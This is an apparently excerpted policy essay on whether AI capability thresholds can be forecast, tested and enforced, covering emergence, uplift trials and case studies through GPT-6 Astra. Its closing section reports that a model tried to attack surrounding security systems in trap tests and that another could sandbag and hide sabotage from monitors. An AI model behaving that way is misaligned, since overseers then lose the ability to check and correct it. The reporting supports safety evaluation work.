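In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results. They mostly plotted accuracy on a task against training compute. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then rose sharply. On a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

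One of their cases shows that experts can misread a model's failure. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding what words mean in different sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without the major design change they had proposed.

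In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) suspected that the scoring method made abilities seem to appear suddenly as models got larger. They had InstructGPT and GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they gave credit only for completely correct answers. They then rescored the same answers by how many symbols would have to change to correct each one, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original score.

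They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, a rise from 49% to 51% in that probability changes the score from zero to one.

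### A task with 50 steps

Both papers can be right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. A model that gets each step right with probability r then completes the task with probability r^50.

| Reliability of each step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.5% |
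| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

Each row has a tenth as many mistakes as the row above. Counting mistakes therefore shows steady improvement, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, while counting completed tasks shows a jump from almost certain failure to probable success, the pattern Wei and colleagues described. A small test can exaggerate the jump. In 100 attempts, the 90% model has about a 60% chance of never succeeding, so it may look wholly incapable.

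If a cyberattack does damage only when every step works, the damage arrives suddenly, however the developer scores the model. Scoring each step gives the developer earlier warning, provided it knows the steps and can grade them, but the forecast has to be precise. For an attack with 50 independent steps, a forecast of 99% reliability per step implies a 61% chance of completing the attack. If the model's reliability is actually 98%, the chance is 36%, and at 99.5% it is 78%.

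Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about scoring. On six of their tasks, loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. They pointed out that this neither explained the jump in accuracy nor predicted when it would come.

Other researchers think some of the jumps are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a smooth score can improve while a model learns nothing useful. Schaeffer and colleagues used one such score, the Brier score, which measures squared error. On questions with four equally likely options, a model that always chooses option A with complete confidence averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues found that some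 abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together during a training run. This is evidence against the idea that every jump comes from how models are scored, though a change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a dangerous skill.

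Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models seem to be mirages, but they said explicitly that they were not claiming models cannot have such abilities. Their result gives developers a reason to look for early signs of an ability, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find any. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went too far in taking the work to mean that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

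### How well forecasts have done

A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably with scale. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Performance on a test of common sense followed a smooth trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make prediction more reliable.

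Forecasting agents' abilities is even harder, because their scores also depend on their tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts benchmark scores in two steps. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and then uses that rating to predict the scores. On past data for leading models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, and about twice that when the forecast started from training compute instead of release date.

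In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues applied their method to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They predicted that the best agents would score 66% in January 2026 and reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic ran only 35 of the challenges. The researchers had also warned that their method ignored recent gains from using more computation per answer. Even so, a company that scheduled its safeguards by the central forecast would have been about ten months late.

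Human forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. In spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly half the pace METR reported in November. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recounts that in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue.

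### A steady average can hide a dangerous skill

The best case that ability can be predicted comes from average scores across many tests. The highest score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Averaging helps because a surprising result on one test has little effect on the overall score. Pimpale and colleagues cite a similar finding by the researcher David Owen, who could use compute to predict overall performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks.

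Even the average has departed suddenly from its trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to other skills. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on the index. A forecaster extending that rate from GPT-4o's score of 128.8 in May 2024 would have expected about 132 by December, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month, more than a year and a half ahead of the old trend.

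The index also can't show which skills contribute to a score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported both a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a board game that AI could not master. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack, and that its hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Someone watching the index could have expected some dangerous skill to improve, but would have needed a separate test to learn that it was hacking.

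Prediction is easier for a company that is catching up to others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to know in advance. A developer who expects to match the loss of an existing model can therefore test that model instead of extrapolating. This gives some support to Nanda's approach of judging InstructGPT as a "GPT-3 level system". The company with the most advanced model has no such model to test. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, since Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring loss can change which of two models appears to perform better at a given loss.

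### The step between one check and the next

A weak forecast is less dangerous if it only has to predict the effect of a small improvement in the model. In the 50-step example, suppose a developer wants to add safeguards once a model completes the task 10% of the time. If it checks a model with 90% reliability per step and next checks one with 99%, the success rate rises from 0.5% to 61% between checks. If it instead checks each time the error rate per step halves, it sees success rates of about 8%, then 28%, then 53%. The developer can see at 8% that the limit is near, and at 28% the model is past it but still far from reliable.

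A safety margin also has to be larger than the amount a model advances between tests. The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy could protect people only if the company tested again before a model had advanced that far.

Public releases now come in fairly small steps. Each model that took the lead on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 beat the previous leader by about three points or less. By comparison, GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5. But outsiders see only released models, and a company's internal models may advance further between public checks.

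If a new model is only slightly more capable than an earlier one, its developer can argue that it falls below the same thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, describes how Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos, and so below the thresholds that Mythos had not passed. He found this sensible, but complained that the autonomy tests were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". An argument from similarity is only as reliable as the tests on the earlier model. It also needs a fixed baseline, which would be the last model the developer tested fully.

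Checks tied to new base models would miss other large gains in ability. DeepSeek made its R1 model by training its V3 model further. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch's index in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain equal to almost six months of progress at the frontier. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training often brings out hidden abilities, so models with similar training compute can differ widely in what they can do.

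Tools can have a similar effect without any training. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The best public set-up, with more elaborate tools and prompts, got 62.2% from the same model. The 50-step task suggests why the gain can be so large. If a model makes a mistake at one step in ten, and a new tool lets it find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5% to 61%. A developer should therefore test again after a major improvement in tools, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

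### A result that would settle the point

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. It made its GPT-4 forecasts later than this, after the training run had started. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) recommends that researchers design tests whose results change predictably with scale, especially for important and complex abilities.

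A decisive experiment would apply both ideas to dangerous tasks. Before each large training run, the developer would forecast the model's results on a set of secret tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and give the forecast to an outside body. The forecast would include an upper limit that the developer was 95% confident the model would not exceed, and would specify the further training and tools the developer expected to use. The tests would score individual steps as well as complete tasks. The outside body would then test the finished model and publish the results.

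If the limits were sound, about one forecast in 20 would be too low. If the forecasts were independent, four or more failures in 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Forecasts for the same model are not independent, so the experiment would have to cover several generations of models. It should also include at least one change of method as large as the arrival of reasoning models, since forecasts are most likely to fail then. If the limits held through such a change, developers could reasonably use forecasts to set thresholds and prepare safeguards. If models repeatedly exceeded the limits, even when developers had measured every step in smaller models, the safeguards would have to be in place before training began.

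## Whether tests can tell which side of a line a model is on

When developers test a model for a dangerous ability, a success is much better evidence than a failure. A model that completes the task has the ability, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to show that others are unlikely to get much better performance from it.

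### How much elicitation can change a score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs, and 62% with better tools and prompts. If a company had set a threshold at 50%, one team's tests would have put the model well below it and another's well above it. Further training can also bring out much more ability, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1.

Refusals can hide ability too. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests but did very well on those they answered. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 70% of the rest right has a raw score of 35%, but someone who bypassed the refusals might get closer to 70%.

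A model may also know something and fail to apply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A test without hints would therefore record a failure even where a user with enough training to supply them might succeed.

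Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, show what a serious effort involves. The company used a version of the model without its trained refusals, gave it search and specialist tools, and rewrote the prompts after studying its failures. It ran the automated tests on several versions from different points in training and reported the highest score. Even so, a developer has to limit the effort it puts into a test. In a test on designing RNA sequences later that year, Anthropic allowed a newer model a million tokens, which cost about $50 at public prices. The people it was compared with were allowed two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's rate of pay. A well-funded attacker might spend far more on the model or on specialists.

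A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately do badly, in which case even good prompts and tools may not reveal what it can do.

### What a run of failures can prove

Even with perfect elicitation, a developer can make only so many attempts. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. The developer can reject any rate that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely, so the highest rate it can't reject is given by:

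(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, or p ≈ 3%

More generally, n failures in a row leave open a success rate of up to about 3/n. A model that failed all 100 of a developer's tests could therefore still have a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, a user who also made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

To keep that user's total chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be under about 0.05% per attempt. To be confident of that, the developer would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row. Running that many trials is feasible for a short hacking task that a computer can score, but hacking is also where attackers can retry most easily. In biology, each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, which slows testing but also limits the attacker.

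Signer asked for a probability below one in a billion. A developer would need about three billion consecutive failures to show by trials alone that a success rate was that low. At one minute each, these would take 5,700 years, or nearly six years with 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel. The result would still cover only one task, attempted in one way, and would be weak evidence about even a slightly different task, because models tend to succeed every time at some tasks and never at others.

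### Why the easy tests run out

Developers can get stronger evidence from a rule-out test, which uses an easier task, as Clymer and colleagues do in an inability argument. For instance, a model that can't answer a virologist's routine questions probably can't guide a novice through a whole project.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out three methods in order of difficulty. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, a bottleneck assessment checks whether it can remove an obstacle that experts think stops most attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill. If no such obstacle is left, the developer can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a large part of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model. The later methods test the real danger more directly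 but take much longer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the easy tests stop working once models pass them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could guide a novice to a biological weapon. A model with this ability would pass an easy biology test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 0.1%, which is reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%.

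A few years later, even models without the dangerous ability have learnt enough biology to pass the same test 95% of the time. When a model passes, the developer can no longer cite a failed test as evidence of safety, but the pass raises the developer's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability only from 10% to 10.4%.

In biology, companies had been able to rely on models doing worse than experts on tests, a co-author of a large laboratory trial recalled in a piece for METR (2026). Then, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That May, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter safeguards, and it applied them. By the time it tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic was leaving out the biology and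 chemistry tests on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the range.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of its rewritten policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its test results. Anthropic said that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

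Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clearer than this, and had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. It could begin its own precautions while still in doubt, but it found that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, because a sceptic who has signed one can keep doubting that a model has crossed the threshold for as long as the tests are ambiguous.

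More tests of the same kind would not necessarily help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a single test was unlikely to settle whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, and that it was still unclear which combination of evidence would.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures the danger more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The trial that Anthropic mentioned, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

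For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, without protocols or teachers. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models.

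Three core tasks imitated the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Two other tasks tested whether they could measure small volumes of liquid and quantities of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the group with AI did so (5.2%), and five in the group without (6.6%). The table compares these results with the numbers that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, and with the average forecasts of experts and superforecasters, converted from percentages.

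| People completing the core tasks | Internet only (76) | With AI (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 14 | 31 |
| Forecast | 9 | 21 |
| Actual | 5 | 4 |

The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. The success rate with AI was an estimated 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is five people in 76, that interval runs from about one success to about 13 among the 77 people with AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the expected number of successes from five to nine or ten.

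The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but it counts strongly against the effect assumed in planning, since four successes would be extremely unlikely if the expected number were 31. According to METR, several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the result, which seems reasonable.

More people succeeded at the separate tasks, which gave the trial more results to compare. In the group with AI, 53 of 77 people grew the cells successfully, against 42 of 76 in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, describes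 this as a positive trend.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task unaided, 28 would succeed with AI on the central estimate, but the range runs from 15 to 52. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Because the range includes both the possibility that AI slightly reduces success and the possibility that it more than doubles it, a company could defend either verdict on whether the uplift is "significant".

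### Weak models or weak users?

A low success rate in an uplift trial can be due to the model or to the people using it. In the trial, 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. If the users were the main obstacle, training them better or improving the interface could help them get much more from the same models.

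However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA and chemicals, the models often named the wrong ones. The group with AI first requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was common. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. This makes the original result less reassuring, because newer models can correct wrong advice, whereas a better model would have changed little if hands-on skill had been the only problem.

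By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, the models they had tested were out of date. According to METR, four new leading models appeared while the trial was still running. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the last weeks, when much of the work was over.

In other respects the trial may have overstated what novices could do. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it simplified some of the tasks. Participants also did not have to combine the stages into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

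### What other uplift trials found

The benefit looks much larger when people work only at a computer. In a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as a group limited to internet searches across eight sets of biological questions and problems. On several tests, they also outperformed trained experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't use the models as effectively as they could have.

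These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, because answering a question about growing cells is easier than keeping them alive for weeks. But questions alone can't test whether a model has crossed a threshold that refers to people making a weapon, and a company that looked at only one of the two studies could wrongly conclude that a model is above or below the threshold.

Anthropic has also tested planning. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used a version of the model without safeguards, and others worked without the model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed this trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

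To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's users also did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. No one produced a complete protocol, and the average for Mythos Preview's users was far from the 1.8 mistakes that Anthropic would have considered notable.

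Anthropic also had the model write protocols on its own in five runs. These averaged 4.0 mistakes, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model, so poor use of the model probably doesn't explain most of the biologists' failures. But the samples are small and the results seem noisy. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the group using its more capable successor. That difference might be due to chance, or to the earlier group having four days instead of three to complete its 16 hours of work.

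In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. By the same formula as for the 100 failed attempts, zero successes among ten people is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Even if one in four biologists could produce a workable plan with the model, a trial this small could miss it. The graders also noticed that the model tended to elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them, which points to a general weakness and adds some weight to the result.

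Anthropic considered these trials along with the opinions of more than a dozen experts who had tried to plan attacks with Mythos Preview. None of them thought its help was comparable to a world-leading specialist's, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. It acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" the model already gave significant help, by making skilled people more productive. Trials can't settle that question, because it is about what the threshold means.

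In June 2026, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5, was below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". It now seems to be getting hard to tell whether models have crossed the threshold for experts and novel weapons, just as it became hard earlier for novices and known weapons.

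### Studies that would narrow the doubt

The simplest improvement is a larger trial. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, accepting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of missing a real effect. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but much of this was fixed, so a trial four times the size should cost less than four times as much.

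Researchers could also measure an intermediate step that more people complete. If 40% of unaided novices completed it, about 95 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. But an attacker who stops at that step harms nobody, so researchers would still need to estimate how often people who reach it go on to finish the project.

To keep up with new models, METR's author proposed running trials about twice a year, or running one continuously and adding participants as each model comes out. Companies could use quick tests in between and check them against the latest trial. The proposal covers only decisions that a company can reverse. If a company planned to publish a model's weights, the trial would have to come first.

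Between trials, researchers could ask each new model the questions recorded in an earlier trial and have experts grade the answers. This would take days instead of months and would show whether the advice had improved, but not what people would have done with better advice or which questions they would have asked next.

Another test design could help show whether poor results come from the model or from users' lack of skill. Researchers could give one group ordinary access to a model and another group weeks of practice or a skilled assistant to write the prompts. If the second group did much better, the first group's results would understate what the model can do, and a determined attacker might also do better than ordinary users. Automated tests could address the same problem by reporting scores at several levels of spending. If a score was still rising at the highest level, the developer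 could not claim to have found the model's limit.

Experts need separate laboratory trials, because they are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe and may need less help. METR's author expects these trials to be harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and novel research has no established procedure to grade it against. The trials would also need close supervision, because one that succeeded too well could create something dangerous.

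Finally, a company could state before a trial which result would lead it to act. A METR author gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect whose implications would be easier to understand. In a group of 77 people with the same unaided success rate as before, that would mean about 17 successes instead of five. The company could also register what it would do if the interval included both a harmless and a dangerous effect, so that even an ambiguous result would lead to a decision made in advance.

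## Whether crossing a line has led to stricter precautions

A company may not keep its promise to act on a test result. A threshold is justified only if crossing it changes what the developer does soon enough to prevent harm. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made enough decisions about individual models for outsiders to check whether this happens.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI restricted a language model for safety reasons years before any company had a capability threshold. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had published a replica. OpenAI had not said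 beforehand which ability would justify holding a model back, so outsiders had no standard to judge the decision by.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help with biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic later said that it had developed the classifiers because of the policy and that the safeguards as a whole came at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the order of events supports it, because Anthropic had described the safeguards long before it had a model that needed them. However, about a week before they took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement to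 exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It justified the change by its threat model, but the timing suggests that it may also have wanted to make the requirement easier to meet.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. It had trained the model to refuse some requests, and it added monitoring of conversations about biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had already described the safeguards and outside help it was arranging.

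In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then, combining training models to refuse requests, classifiers, and searches for misuse after the fact.

In all three cases the company acted because the model might have crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof. It announced its conclusion on the same day it released the model. The threshold changed the conditions of release, but there was no public sign that it had delayed any of the releases.

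Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly in April 2026, offering it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Yet the model had not crossed a threshold for hacking, because Anthropic's scaling policy did not have one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, the policy's previous version listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", and the February rewrite removed the reference without explanation. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June.

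The Mythos decision shows that a company can take a costly precaution without a threshold requiring it. It also weakens the case that thresholds caused the other decisions, since a company that was worried enough might have acted anyway.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best test so far of whether a threshold triggers stricter precautions, because OpenAI's rules for the Critical level apply to development as well as release. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. The table shows what OpenAI did before and after that decision.

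| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face breach | None announced | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it again |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
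| 18 August | "May" be Critical | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | No new judgement | Started the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release, with limited access to the strongest cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Critical | Began the release |

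OpenAI's uncertainty about whether Astra was Critical led to more precautions than its final decision did. It had most of them in place before it declared the model Critical, and it said in the post announcing that decision that they were good enough. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, the precautions would have started 25 days later, while staff continued to train and use the model.

It is harder to say how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the breach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)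 also describes stricter controls on training and testing after the breach, then a further tightening once Astra seemed close to Critical.

The risk of losing staff may also have influenced the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left.

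The monitoring shows the threshold's own effect most clearly. After the breach, OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. It also applied its strictest security to work with Astra, though on 18 August a significant amount of that work was still waiting to meet the standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

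Under the framework, OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the controls, and it started its largest training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This is consistent with a rule that requires safeguards during development, but it would surprise someone who thought development stops at the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its cyber abilities.

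### What the safeguards on Astra achieved

OpenAI planned for two dangers, a malicious user and a model that takes unauthorised actions itself. It trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would get through about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

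OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the restriction also prevents some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' harmless work.

The second danger is harder to judge. OpenAI built traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection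 and could sometimes hide sabotage. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it released Astra.

In its defence, OpenAI says that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke security rules less often than Sol. But before Bostrom's treacherous turn, a model would also behave well in tests and be able to hide its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A developer applying the framework strictly could have asked for better evidence on this point before release.

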